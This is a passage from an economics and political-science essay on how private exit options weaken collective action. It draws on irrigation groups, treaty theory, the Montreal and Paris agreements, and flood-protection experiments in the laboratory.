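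Reservoir operators measured the water where it entered the canal and sent one bill to each water user group, which usually had 20 to 40 farmers. The members divided the bill according to the area they farmed. In a group of 30 with equal fields, a farmer who used an extra 100 cubic metres at 0.06 yuan per cubic metre added 6 yuan to the bill but paid only 0.20 yuan of it. Individual farmers therefore had very little reason to save water unless somebody watched them, even though the group as a whole would benefit.

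In 2008, the International Rice Research Institute and Wuhan University surveyed 135 farm households in 67 of these groups. Fifty-one households had given up reservoir water entirely and relied on private ponds or pumps. Another 25 had formed smaller groups with their neighbours. The other 59 had stayed in groups that had either appointed a water manager or changed nothing.

At moderate prices, more groups appointed managers and more farmers formed small groups. Farmers in both arrangements used less water. Farmers who paid by area and had changed nothing used enough reservoir water to cover their fields to a depth of 232 millimetres over the season. Those in groups with a manager used 102 millimetres, and those in the new small groups used 89.

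At high prices, more farmers left the reservoir for private irrigation, and those who remained were less likely to have a manager or a small group. Among those still using the reservoir, water use fell as the price rose to about 0.07 yuan, but rose again beyond that. If farmers who had left are counted as using none, raising the price above this level produced no clear water saving.

This is surprising, because a smaller group should make each member more careful. With ten members left instead of thirty, a farmer pays a tenth of the cost of any extra water they take, instead of a thirtieth. The likely explanation is that the departures left gaps between the remaining fields. In this hilly country, farmers can't see much beyond the next field, and a neighbour who has switched to a pond no longer notices or cares who is taking too much from the canal, so a manager would have to do more of the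 watching alone.

The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence that high prices drove people out, because farmers who stayed despite a high price may have needed more water for reasons the survey didn't record. Still, the case shows how a farmer who leaves can harm the group even when he takes nothing and frees up water for everyone else.

It also gives some evidence on who leaves. Farmers were more likely to go private if their group had more ponds per member before the reform, and if their own soil was sandy and lost water quickly. The size of a farmer's paddy field made no clear difference. Land was fairly evenly divided in these groups, so this is a poor test of whether the rich leave first, though a well-placed pond may have been worth more than a slightly larger farm.

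### An agency that needs some pressure, but not too much

Departures may also affect the organisation that repairs the canal. Shin (2020), in *Internal Stresses and Social Feedback Mechanisms in Social-Ecological Systems*, modelled a government irrigation agency whose farmers can switch to private tubewells, stay and complain, or stay and say nothing. In the model, the agency ignores small losses, works harder as they grow, and gives up once they are too large to bear.

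In Shin's main example, 100 farmers pay the same fee. The agency loses one fee when a farmer leaves, and each complaint creates extra work worth a fifth of a fee. If everyone stays and complains, the agency loses the equivalent of 20 fees. An agency that acts once its losses reach 10 fees will keep the canal in full repair without anyone leaving, but one that waits until they reach 25 will let the canal decay until some farmers switch to tubewells.

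Suppose a typhoon damages the canal and 40 farmers leave. If the other 60 all complain, the loss is 40 plus 12, or 52 fees. An agency that gives up when the loss reaches 50 fees stops making repairs, more farmers leave, and the canal collapses. An agency that can bear a loss of 80 fees repairs the canal, and if it also acts quickly, all the farmers eventually return.

Silent farmers can keep repairs going in such a crisis. If half of the remaining 60 say nothing, the loss is only 46, and even the weaker agency continues to maintain the canal. In normal times, though, silence harms upkeep. A farmer who keeps quiet gets the same canal as one who complains, without the effort, so in the model complaints gradually die out. Only departures then put pressure on the agency, and the canal never returns to full repair.

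The Philippine irrigation agency faced a problem similar to that of a school that has lost too many pupils to recover. From 1981 it had to cover its running costs mainly from farmers' fees. Farmers paid these in rice, so the value of the fees fell with the price of rice. The agency could no longer afford enough field staff and handed over part of the work to the associations.

Shin's farmers all have the same amount of land, so the model can't show what happens when the wealthy leave. The Philippine agency charged by the hectare, so losing one large farmer would cost it as much revenue as losing many small ones. The departure of a few large farmers might then be enough to push a lazy agency to act, or to bankrupt a weak one. The model uses invented numbers, and no field study has yet established real agencies' limits, so it is better at explaining why past departures had such different effects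 than at predicting the effects of the next one.

### What kept people at the canal

In the villages Bardhan studied, the elite broke the water rules more often than other farmers did, but they did so less often where they had written the rules themselves. This may only mean that they wrote rules they found easy to follow. Farmers as a whole kept to the rules best where they believed everybody had helped to make them.

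Villages with more unequal landholdings were also more likely to divide maintenance work in proportion to land, and this rule was associated with better cooperation. So large owners often accepted a larger share of the work. This suggests that a village needn't always offer its wealthiest members a reduced share, though it is consistent with the participation condition, since they also received more of the water. According to *Water Community* (2000), Bardhan's chapter on cooperation over irrigation in Tamil Nadu, farmers also cooperated more in small, socially similar groups, where guards watched the water, and where the village was in dispute with other villages over water.

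Outside help can make up for some disadvantages. Farmers and association leaders in the Philippines singled out a few local irrigation agency officials who spent much of their time persuading people to work together and helping them deal with other government offices. All seven associations with such an official were active. Fujita and colleagues warn that an equally devoted official in a hopeless place might have failed and so never been singled out.

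Making the shared resource more valuable should also help. Krakowski and Mazur (2025), in *Decentralization of Irrigation and Conflict in India*, studied Indian states that handed irrigation over to local control at different times. The reforms reduced rural riots and the conflicts that villagers reported. Krakowski and Mazur attribute this partly to people having more to lose from conflict. They also find that more labour went into farming and that cooperation grew stronger, which extended irrigation and raised productivity. They did not study whether well owners returned to the canals. But if better irrigation draws people into farm work, a group may be able to compete with outside jobs by improving its irrigation.

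Fishing communities have often limited both entry and exit by restricting membership. Shin compared 30 self-governing fishing groups in South Korea, reasoning that their members can't easily move to a better group and so have to rely on voice. Shin found that groups needed an informal way to settle disputes in order to succeed. Formal monitoring and penalties that increased with each offence were less essential, and groups that harvested only stationary species, such as shellfish, could succeed without them.

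## Treaty theory since the 1990s: agreements that any member may leave

A fishing group can control its own membership, and a government can make a farmer pay for water, but nobody has that kind of power over a state. A state can refuse to sign a treaty. If it signs one and breaks it, the injured states can take it to the International Court of Justice, but according to an FAO chapter on environmental treaties, nobody can force it to defend itself there or accept a punishment.

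Leaving a climate treaty is easier than leaving a shared canal. A farmer who switches to a well gives up the canal's water, but a state that leaves a climate treaty still benefits when other states cut their emissions, which makes it a free rider. If it can also afford sea walls and air conditioning, it needs those cuts less and has less reason to make its own.

### How many countries will sign

No outside authority can force countries to stay in a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) asked how many countries would join such a treaty and how much they would achieve. In his first model, the members choose their actions together to maximize their joint benefit, while each outsider does what is best for itself. The treaty is stable if no member wants to leave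 and no outsider wants to join.

The FAO chapter works through an example from an earlier version of Barrett's paper. Ten identical countries can cut pollution, and each unit cut is worth 10 to every country. Cutting gets more expensive as a country does more of it. If *Q* is the total cut and *q* is a country's own, its net benefit is

10*Q* − 0.125*q*².

A country acting alone cuts only 40 units, because another unit would cost it more than the 10 it would gain. Treaty members also count the benefit of each cut to the other members, so two members cut 80 units each and three cut 120 each.

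| Members | Each member cuts | Each member's net benefit | Each outsider's net benefit | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If two countries have signed, a third gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and the model assumes it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 as a member but 6,200 by staying out. The treaty therefore has only three members, and their cooperation raises the total by 19,200, about 12 per cent of what full cooperation would add.

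When a country leaves, the remaining members cut less because they no longer take its interests into account. This penalty is credible because cutting less is in their own interest, but it is too weak to hold a large treaty together. If one of four members leaves, the other three lower their cuts from 160 units each to 120. The leaver loses some clean air but saves much more by reducing its own cuts.

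With other assumptions about costs and benefits, anywhere from none to all of the countries may sign. Even so, Barrett concluded that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. According to the FAO chapter, a treaty gets many signatories only when cooperation would add little to what countries would have done anyway, so a large number of signatories is poor evidence that a treaty works.

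### Four states, each of them needed

Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) used a simpler model in which each country either acts or doesn't. Suppose four countries can each act at a cost of 10, and each action brings 3 to every country, including the one that acts. If all four act, each gets 12 and nets 2.

If one state left and the others carried on, it would get 9 without spending anything. But the three remaining actions would also bring each of the other states only 9, which is 1 less than it spends, so they would stop too. The state that left would then get nothing instead of 2, so no state gains by leaving.

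In this version of the model, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of acting divided by the benefit of one action. Here that ratio is 10/3, so four states sign, however many states there are. A fifth state would get 12 by staying out and only 5 by joining. With a hundred states, four would still sign, and the hundred together would get 1,160 out of a possible 29,000.

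Barrett gives numerical examples in which, perversely, more countries cooperate when cooperation is worth less. If acting costs a country 149 and each action brings every country 1, then 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, and each nets 1. If acting costs 4 and each action brings every country 3, each of 150 countries could net 446, but only two will sign. The larger benefit makes cooperation more valuable, but it also lets a smaller group gain by continuing without the others.

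States that deal with one another over many years cannot credibly threaten to stop acting forever after a single defection. The threat would deter any sufficiently patient state that believed it, but after a defection all of them would be better off resuming cooperation, and diplomats can always meet to arrange this. Barrett therefore considered a milder punishment, in which the offender acts alone for one period while the others rest. In the four-state example, the three others get 3 each during that period, more than the 2 they would get by resuming cooperation at once, so they will carry out the punishment. With five states, resuming at once would give each of them 5, so they would rather forgive the offender, and the threat is not credible.

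The same reasoning applies to a dispute among international law scholars over whether treaties need sanctions. Abram and Antonia Chayes thought states mostly keep their promises because they accept a norm of doing so. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states comply so often because they avoid promising much. Barrett assumed that every signatory keeps its word and found that cooperation was still limited, because no norm obliges a state to sign.

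His results concern states, and he warned against applying them to other groups without care. Firms, for example, can often write contracts that a court will enforce, although a voluntary AI safety pledge is not enforceable in this way.

### One state builds a wall

Barrett's four states are identical. If one of them buys protection, such as a sea wall, the value it gets from each action might fall from 3 to 2. When all four act, that state then gets 8 and pays 10, a net loss of 2. Leaving would give it 0, so the participation condition fails for that state. Once it leaves, the other three stop acting as well, and all four lose the treaty.

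The other states can pay the protected state to stay. They net 2 each while the treaty lasts, a joint surplus of 6, and the protected state needs at least 2. The table shows what happens as its protection improves.

| What each action is worth to the protected state | Its net benefit if all four act | Smallest payment that keeps it in | What the other three have left of their 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
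| 3 (no protection) | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | −10 | 10 | They cannot afford it |

When the protected state's benefit is 1, the payment needed to keep it in the treaty uses up the whole surplus, so the other members have no reason to prefer the treaty to its collapse. When its benefit is 0, they cannot afford a payment large enough to keep it in. Its duties and its cost of acting are unchanged, but it no longer needs what the treaty provides.

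Like the large farmer with a well, the protected state can hold out for more than the minimum. At a benefit of 2, it could demand nearly 6 and end up with almost 4, compared with 2 before it built the wall. A cheap wall might therefore be worth building just for the bargaining power.

The three other states also have to fund the payment. If they share it equally, each pays about 0.67. But if one refuses, the remaining two would still gain by paying 1 each, so each of the three has reason to hope that the other two will pay. They also need to pay the protected state as it acts, because a state paid in advance can still leave.

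A second FAO chapter examines this problem for biodiversity. Rich countries benefit when tropical countries conserve their forests and may pay them to do so, but each rich country would prefer the others to pay. In one simulation with 20 donors, cooperation would have added about 1,823 to their joint benefit, but no more than three donors could sustain it. In a simulation where as many as 71 donors could sustain cooperation, it would have added only 0.02.

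The wall does much less damage to the treaty if the treaty can work without the state the wall protects. With five states, the four unprotected ones can sustain the treaty by themselves, and one state would have stayed out even without the wall. A wealthy state's private protection threatens a treaty most when the other states cannot reach the necessary scale without that state.

### Dikes or windmills

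Countries can respond to climate change by cutting emissions (mitigation) and by protecting themselves from the damage (adaptation). Mitigation helps every country, while adaptation such as a dike helps only the people it protects. In *Dikes versus Windmills*, Barrett (2020) extended the theory of climate treaties to countries that choose whether to mitigate and whether to adapt. He thought the model offered another way of looking at the problem, not a neat solution.

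One would expect adaptation, such as building dikes, to weaken climate treaties. A country acting alone cuts emissions until cutting another tonne would cost more than the harm that tonne would do at home, and adaptation reduces that harm. In their survey *Adaptation and mitigation strategies against climate change*, Breton and Sbragia (2025) report a general finding by Ingham and colleagues that adaptation and emission cuts are substitutes, so cheaper adaptation leads to more emissions. Countries acting separately also adapt more than they would if they cooperated, because they face more damage.

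Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016), in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game*, show that adaptation can make self-enforcing agreements larger and better for everyone under certain conditions. Without adaptation, a country usually responds to its neighbours' emission cuts by cutting less itself, because the problem has become smaller. With adaptation, it may instead build a lower dike, which leaves it more exposed to the remaining emissions and makes its own cuts more valuable to it. If this effect is strong enough, cuts by some countries lead others to cut more, and a country that leaves the treaty can expect the others to cut less in response.

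This is a real objection to the idea that private protection must crowd out shared effort. But it depends on countries adjusting their dikes to what the others do, and the state in the four-state example had already built its wall. The countries in the model are also identical, so they can all buy protection on the same terms, and the model doesn't show what happens when only the rich can afford it.

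Another model gives less cause for hope. In *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game*, countries decide on adaptation before they choose their emissions. A treaty that includes every country can be stable, but only if adaptation is extremely effective. In that case, the countries presumably have much less climate damage left to prevent together. Laboratory experiments have since tested how people choose between shared and private protection from a flood.

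### An exit clause as insurance

Most treaty models assume that members can always leave, but negotiators can make leaving easier or harder. Some treaties let a member leave at any time, others require notice or a wait of several years, and a few require the member to give reasons. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Some withdrawals were routine, as when a state left an old treaty because it had ratified a newer version.

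Helfer argues that making a treaty easy to leave can encourage more states to join and to promise more. Suppose a state thinks it is equally likely to gain 6 or lose 8 from a treaty. If it can never leave, it expects to lose 1 and refuses to sign. If it can leave as soon as the treaty turns out badly, before bearing the loss, it expects to gain 3 and signs.

The drawback of easy exit is that other members may hesitate to invest. Suppose a partner spends 2 on new equipment, which is wasted if a state leaves, but nets 3 if the state stays. At even odds, the partner gains 0.5 on average. At a 70 per cent chance of departure, it expects to lose 0.5 and will not invest. Easy exit also tempts a state to leave, or threaten to, whenever its obligations become inconvenient. Helfer therefore sees negotiators as looking for an exit clause strict enough to discourage opportunists but not so strict that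 cautious states refuse to sign or later break the treaty in secret.

Omitting an exit clause does not reliably keep states in a treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally may not leave such a treaty. But Indonesia had left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies had left the World Health Organization before that, although neither organisation's founding treaty provided for withdrawal. They returned within a few years, and the organisations agreed to describe their departure as a temporary absence.

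Helfer also connects treaty exit to Hirschman's concept of voice. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, taking its funding with it, and returned after they had changed in ways it wanted. It also gave notice that it would leave a treaty on airlines' liability, then withdrew the notice once it had won new rules. The same notice from a poorer member would have had much less effect. But a state that actually leaves loses its seat at the meetings where the remaining members revise the rules.

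A state that leaves a treaty may also lose some goodwill. Averell Schmidt studied all treaties registered with the UN and found that after a state withdraws, the other members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. He attributes this to their direct experience of the withdrawal. A powerful state may be willing to accept this.

A state that follows a treaty's withdrawal rules has not broken the treaty, so the other members cannot lawfully retaliate by breaking it themselves. They can try to exclude that state from the treaty's benefits, but this is impossible when the benefit is a stable climate or an intact ozone layer.

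### What Montreal could withhold

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members. Article 4, in the text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required each member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Members were then to list products containing those chemicals and ban imports of these products from non-members as well. The amended text, also published by UNEP, exempts non-members that can show they comply fully with the controls, so a state could avoid the ban without joining if it did its share to protect the ozone layer.

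In the four-state example, the state whose benefit per action had fallen to 2 would stay without any payment if leaving meant a loss of trade worth more than 2. If its benefit had fallen to 0, the loss would have to exceed 10. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the negotiations on a plastics treaty, presents rules on trade with non-parties as a way to encourage states to join and to stop outsiders from benefiting for free.

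Duncan Brack reports that the Montreal negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the treaty's trade rules. Some had mainly wanted more countries to join, while others had wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. The rules could serve both aims, because a factory that moved would lose its customers in the member countries.

According to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 1997, and every UN member eventually did. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riders. But he found that banning the chemicals brought such large benefits at such low cost that every industrial country would have wanted to do it alone. These countries resembled Olson's large farmer before she could buy a well. The difficulty was bringing in poorer countries, which received money from a fund to help them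 comply. Montreal is good evidence that trade rules and payments can widen a treaty, but it hardly tested whether they can keep in a rich state that wants to leave.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate in a climate treaty. Ozone-destroying chemicals went into a limited range of products, but making almost anything uses energy, so a ban broad enough to hurt a large economy would also hurt the countries that imposed it. Those countries might prefer to let the large economy leave the treaty. Barrett recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol did something similar for hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, and includes a future ban on trading them with non-members. The United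 States ratified the amendment in 2022.

### Leaving Paris twice

The Paris Agreement, adopted in 2015 to limit climate change, does not restrict trade with non-members. Each member sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. A member can give notice of withdrawal after being bound by the agreement for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later.

The clause delayed the first American withdrawal, which took effect more than three years after President Trump announced it on 1 June 2017. The agreement had been in force only since 4 November 2016, so his government could not give notice until 4 November 2019. It did so that day, and the United States left exactly a year later. President Biden applied to rejoin on 20 January 2021, and the country was a member again 30 days later. The three-year wait had already passed when Trump returned to office, so the second withdrawal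 took only about a year. He ordered it on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

Trump said in 2017 that he was willing to negotiate better terms. France, Germany and Italy replied the same day that the Paris Agreement was not open to renegotiation, and in July the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, called it irreversible. No other country withdrew, and Nicaragua and Syria joined before the end of the year. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany doubled their pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries and had lost its American contributions.

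No other country had left when the second American withdrawal took effect. In November 2025 the other members met in Belém, Brazil, without an official American delegation. They called for tripling adaptation finance by 2035 but could not agree on a plan to move away from fossil fuels.

So the agreement did not collapse when a very wealthy member left, although the four-state example would suggest that it should. One reason may be that no member's pledge formally depended on anyone else's, so the others could carry on without rewriting the agreement. This also meant that the United States gave up little by leaving. Although no other member left, the withdrawals may still have done harm, because the others might have promised more had the United States stayed, and nobody can observe what they would have promised.

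In 2017 Trump objected mainly to the Paris Agreement's cost to American workers and to terms that he thought favoured China and India. A wealthy state's capacity to adapt to climate change may make it easier to act on such objections, but the dates of the US withdrawals and the speeches alone do not show that this capacity caused the decisions to leave or made them easier.

The closest thing to a trade measure has come from outside the Paris Agreement. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of goods such as steel and cement, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge depends on the emissions from making the goods, so it applies to American steel whether or not the United States belongs to the agreement.

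## Laboratory experiments since 2019: private solutions to a shared danger

Laboratory researchers can compare how people behave with and without a private way to escape a shared danger, which no one studying the Paris Agreement can do. They can put the same people in the same danger several times and change only the price of protecting oneself. Since 2019, psychologists and economists have done this with a game in which the danger is usually described as a flood.

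### One dam for the village or one for each house

The sea is about to flood a village. The villagers can build a dam around the whole village, which protects everyone, including people who paid nothing. Each villager can also build a dam around their own house, a private substitute that protects nobody else.

In *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, Gross and De Dreu (2019) turned this choice into a game, which 160 people played in groups of four at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Each player received 10 points in each of ten rounds and divided them between a common pool, a private pool and savings. The common dam cost 160 points. At the end, players kept their savings only if the common pool had reached that total or they had paid for a private dam.

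If four players split the cost of the common dam equally, each pays 40 points and keeps 60. The private dam cost 80, 70, 60, 50 or 40 points, and every group played at all five prices. When it cost 80 points, 80 per cent of the players solved the problem together. When it cost 40, the same as an equal share of the common dam, 99 per cent built their own.

At the prices in between, many players paid more than they needed to. On average, groups switched to the common dam only when a private one cost more than 68 points, over 1.7 times the 40 points each player would pay for an equal share of the common dam. Gross and De Dreu describe this as a saving of more than 70 per cent, which they calculate relative to the 40-point share. The saving is about 41 per cent of the private dam's price.

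This reluctance may have been reasonable, because a private dam is certain to work, while the common one depends on three other people. If a player contributes her 40 points and thinks the common dam has a probability *p* of being finished, joining brings her 60*p* points on average. The table compares this with what she keeps by building alone.

| Price of a private dam | What she keeps by building it | Lowest *p* at which joining pays as well |
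|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 33% |
| 70 | 30 | 50% |
| 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 50 | 50 | 83% |
| 40 | 60 | 100% |

At the switching point of 68, *p* is a little over one half, so the groups behaved roughly as if their members thought the common dam was as likely to fail as to succeed. The calculation ignores the chance to change plans between rounds, but it shows how the participation condition can fail even when everyone would gain from cooperating, because a member who doubts that the others will cooperate values staying at less than its full worth.

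Groups wasted the most at the middle prices, where some players paid into the common pool while others saved for private dams. On average across all five prices, a group could have saved 45 points by coordinating on the common dam.

Selfishness alone did not explain who built private dams. In a separate task, players divided money between themselves and a stranger. Those who gave the stranger more also tended to pay more towards the common dam and save less for themselves, but this generosity did not predict how much they spent on private dams. Free riders were also no quicker than players who had paid their full share to switch to private dams as the price fell. Gross and De Dreu suggest that some people may simply like to be independent, but acknowledge that their design cannot separate this from fear that the common dam will fail.

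In a second experiment, players could punish one another after each round by giving up one point to take three from somebody else. In many earlier experiments without private solutions, such punishment made people contribute more to the group. Here it also led more groups to build the common dam, but free riding stayed as common as before and the groups ended up poorer.

The most generous contributors mainly punished the players who were building private dams. The generous players had some reason to do this, because free riders usually put more into the common pool than the players who were saving for their own dams. Unlike the neighbours of a farmer who has left a canal, they could still punish people who had opted out, but those people punished them back.

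### Two richer players and two poorer ones

In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) gave some players a better exit option than others, whereas everyone in the first game had the same one. They put 200 people into 50 groups of four. In half of the groups, each member received 90 points per round. In the other half, two members received 120 and two received 60, and these roles never changed, unlike in the tax experiment by Buckley, Cuff and colleagues.

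Each round now had a separate flood, and the common dam cost 180 points. The groups played ten rounds without private dams, then ten more at each of four prices for a private dam (75, 65, 55 and 45 points).

Without private dams, groups built the common dam about 78 per cent of the time, and unequal groups did about as well as equal ones. Cooperation fell steadily as private dams became cheaper. At a price of 45, equal groups never built the common dam, and 93 per cent of their members protected themselves privately. Unequal groups still built it 26 per cent of the time, and only 55 per cent of their members protected themselves privately.

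The results do not show that inequality protected the poor. When a private dam costs 45 points, an equal group loses nothing by giving up the common dam, because each member pays 45 either way. In an unequal group, only the common dam lets the richer members pay more. If everyone contributes half of their points, the richer members pay 60 each and the poorer ones 30.

A richer member who cares only about her own points will contribute no more to the common dam than she would need to build a private one, which limits how much the poorer members can expect from her.

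| Price of a private dam | Richer member keeps by building alone | Poorer member keeps by building alone | Most a poorer member can keep if the richer ones do no worse than alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 45 | Cannot afford it | 45 |
| 65 | 55 | Cannot afford it | 35 |
| 55 | 65 | 5 | 25 |
| 45 | 75 | 15 | 15 |

Each time the price falls by 10, the richer members gain 10 more by leaving, and the best deal the poorer members can get worsens by 10. At a price of 45, the poorer members can gain from the common dam only if the richer ones are willing to lose by it. A quarter of the unequal groups still built the dam, so some richer members evidently accepted that loss.

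In practice the poorer members often got less than this. They had 120 points between them, too few to build the common dam without help, and richer members frequently gave nothing towards it. The poorer members still put a larger share of their points into the common pool than anyone else. When the pool was too small to build the dam, they lost whatever they had kept, and they ran the highest risk of ending a round with nothing. The gap in earnings between rich and poor widened as private dams became cheaper.

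Richer members also seem to have used private dams to put pressure on the others. They tended to stop supporting the common dam when the poorer members had been contributing less. At prices of 75 and 65, which only the richer members could afford, the poorer members responded by contributing more. Like the large farmer with a well, the richer members could carry out their threat to withdraw and still be protected from flooding.

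Over successive rounds, equal groups got better at building the common dam when private dams cost 75 or 65, whereas unequal groups improved only when there were no private dams.

Richer members who had been more generous to a stranger in the separate task contributed more to the common dam, and the poorer members of their groups earned more. In the first experiment, by contrast, generosity did not predict spending on private dams. This may be because the players in that experiment were equals, so a player who built a private dam left behind people who could also build one.

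Gross and colleagues also offered the groups a way to resolve the conflict. After the last round at each price, the members voted on whether to let an outsider decide how all four should spend their points. If a majority agreed, the outsider's decision replaced the result of that round. The outsiders were 61 other participants, who received a flat fee and so had nothing to gain from favoring either side.

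In the unequal groups, 51 per cent of the poorer members voted for the outsider, compared with 37 per cent of the richer ones, and a majority agreed to one only about 30 per cent of the time. The richer members had good reason to object, because the outsiders preferred the common dam and used it to narrow the gap at the richer members' expense. The poorer members' votes are more surprising, since barely half of them wanted this help. They did not learn what any outsider had decided until the end of the experiment, so they may not have known whom an outsider would favour.

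### Voting to give up the private dam

Gross and Böhm (2020), in *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality*, tested a less drastic remedy than handing all decisions to a stranger. Groups could vote to abolish private solutions but otherwise went on making their own choices. They voted overwhelmingly in favour. Cooperation then increased and inequality fell, especially between members who had differed in their ability to protect themselves.

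Even a rich member might vote to ban private dams, because she can keep more points if the group builds the common dam. In the table above, when a private dam costs 75, a richer member keeps 45 points by building alone but 60 if everyone gives half of their points to the common dam. However, the other richer member may build alone and leave the common dam unfinished, and a ban removes that risk. The richer fisher in the two-season fishery gained in a similar way by letting the poorer one police him.

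When a private dam costs 45, however, the same member keeps 75 by building alone, and a ban would probably cost her money. Gross and Böhm found that support for a ban fell as private solutions became more affordable. This makes the remedy hard to use, because groups are least willing to ban private solutions when they are most widely used. A group that wants such a rule would do better to adopt it while private protection is still expensive.

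A ban is also much easier to enforce in a laboratory, where the experimenter can remove the private option. A town can close a private school, but the members of a climate treaty cannot stop a rich state from building sea walls, and few people would want them to.

People who expect to become rich may be less keen on the common solution even while they are poor. Kuzeljevic (2025), in *Cooperation or Self-Reliance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, asked 125 people to imagine themselves in a group of three poor and two rich members. Gross and Böhm had used the same mix, with 80 points for each poor member and 130 for each rich one. Members received their points in two rounds. In some versions of the game, poor members had a 50 per cent chance of becoming rich in the second round, and rich members had a 75 per cent chance of becoming poor.

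The chance of moving up led people to put more into private protection and less into the common solution. The risk of moving down made no clear difference. The budget alone could explain much of this, though Kuzeljevic was interested in how prospects change people's preferences. Private protection cost 70 points. A poor member had 80, so buying it left 10, and the chance of moving up raised the expected total to 92.5. A rich member who became poor still had 105, enough to buy private protection.

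### The same game in 34 countries

After the first Leiden experiment, Michael Varnum, a psychologist who was not involved, pointed out in Scientific American's *How We Roll* that Dutch students live in a country with good public services. He guessed that the effects would be stronger in more unequal countries such as the United States.

*The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the game, played by 7,504 students. Each group had two rich members with 120 points each and two poor members with 80 each. The common solution cost 160 points and a private one cost 60. A group would have 240 points left if it built only the common solution, but 160 if every member bought a private one.

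The average group ended up with 86 points. It would have kept almost twice as much if all four members had bought only private protection. About 61 per cent of groups built the common solution, but in four fifths of those groups at least one member had also bought private protection. Only 15 of the 1,876 groups kept the full 240 points.

Groups in which nobody bought private protection kept an estimated 167 points on average, compared with 76 where all four members bought it and 54 where three did. Groups therefore did worst when three members had private protection and the fourth still depended on a common solution that the others no longer needed.

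One change in the rules may have increased the waste. In the first Leiden experiment, everyone could see how the others had divided their points. The students in the 34 countries saw only the total in the common pool, so they could not tell whether the others were buying private protection. A cautious player might well have contributed to the pool and bought private protection too.

In every country, rich players bought private protection more often than poor ones. Overall, 62 per cent of the rich and 32 per cent of the poor did so. Before the game, the students said that a fair contribution to the common solution would be about 43 per cent of a rich player's points and 40 per cent of a poor player's. The poor gave almost exactly that, while the rich gave 31 per cent. About 16 per cent of the poor ended the game without protection, compared with 6 per cent of the rich. Inequality rose in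 all 34 countries.

Some groups assigned the larger sums by lottery, and others gave them to the members who did best in five minutes of adding up numbers. The rich bought private protection equally often in both cases. This is a weak test of whether people feel entitled to wealth they have earned, because five minutes of arithmetic is very different from earning money over a career.

Malthouse and colleagues found little support for Varnum's guess. The countries ranged from fairly equal ones to highly unequal South Africa, but of the national characteristics they tested, only cultural values helped to explain the use of both kinds of protection. Students bought private protection more often in countries whose culture puts more weight on hierarchy and on mastering one's surroundings, and less often where it puts more weight on harmony. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and students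 in some countries may have been more used to such games than those in others.

They also looked for behaviour that was associated with success everywhere. The odds of building the common solution were 11 per cent higher for each extra point a group put into the common pool in the first round, and 56 per cent higher for each extra member who tended to match what the others had given. Early contributions may persuade doubters that the common solution will succeed, which would fit the calculation for the Leiden game. But groups that give a lot at the start may simply contain more cooperative people, in which case asking other groups to contribute earlier would achieve less.

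All the groups in this study could buy private protection, so the study cannot show how much better they would have done without that option. The best evidence on this is still the 2020 Leiden experiment, in which the same groups played both with and without private dams.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums. In the 2020 experiment, a player who kept 75 points in a round instead of 15 gained 30 cents. In the 34-country study, the average player earned £5.20. Malthouse and colleagues argue that students in comparable studies have behaved much like the wider population, but the small stakes are a more serious concern. Being generous with 30 cents costs little, so wealthy people may contribute less when their own house is at risk. On the other hand, players in separate cubicles could not bargain with or shame one another, as farmers on a canal can. The experiments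 are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

### Groups that form after the doubters have left

An exit option can also make cooperation easier. In *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration when groups form flexibly*, Mori, Hanaki and Kameda (2024) studied projects that people can decline to join, such as a new company. Each player starts with 10 points. Anyone who stays out receives another 10 for certain. Those who join are randomly placed in groups of five, where each member either contributes the 10 points or keeps them. If enough members contribute, everyone in the group receives 30 points, including those who kept theirs. If too few do, the contributions are lost.

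Suppose first that the project needs contributions from all five members and that nobody can stay out. A player who doubts the others will keep her 10 points, which makes the project fail. If she thinks each of the other four will contribute with probability γ, contributing earns her 30γ⁴ points on average, which is at least 10 when γ is about 76 per cent or higher.

If she can instead stay out and receive 20 in total, she joins only if 30γ⁴ is at least 20, which requires γ to be at least about 90 per cent. More people will therefore stay out. But nobody has reason to join and then keep their points, because that brings only 10, compared with 20 for staying out. Members can work out that everyone who joins should contribute, so they can trust one another. If the project needs only four or two contributors, a member can still gain by free riding, so the theory gives a less definite answer.

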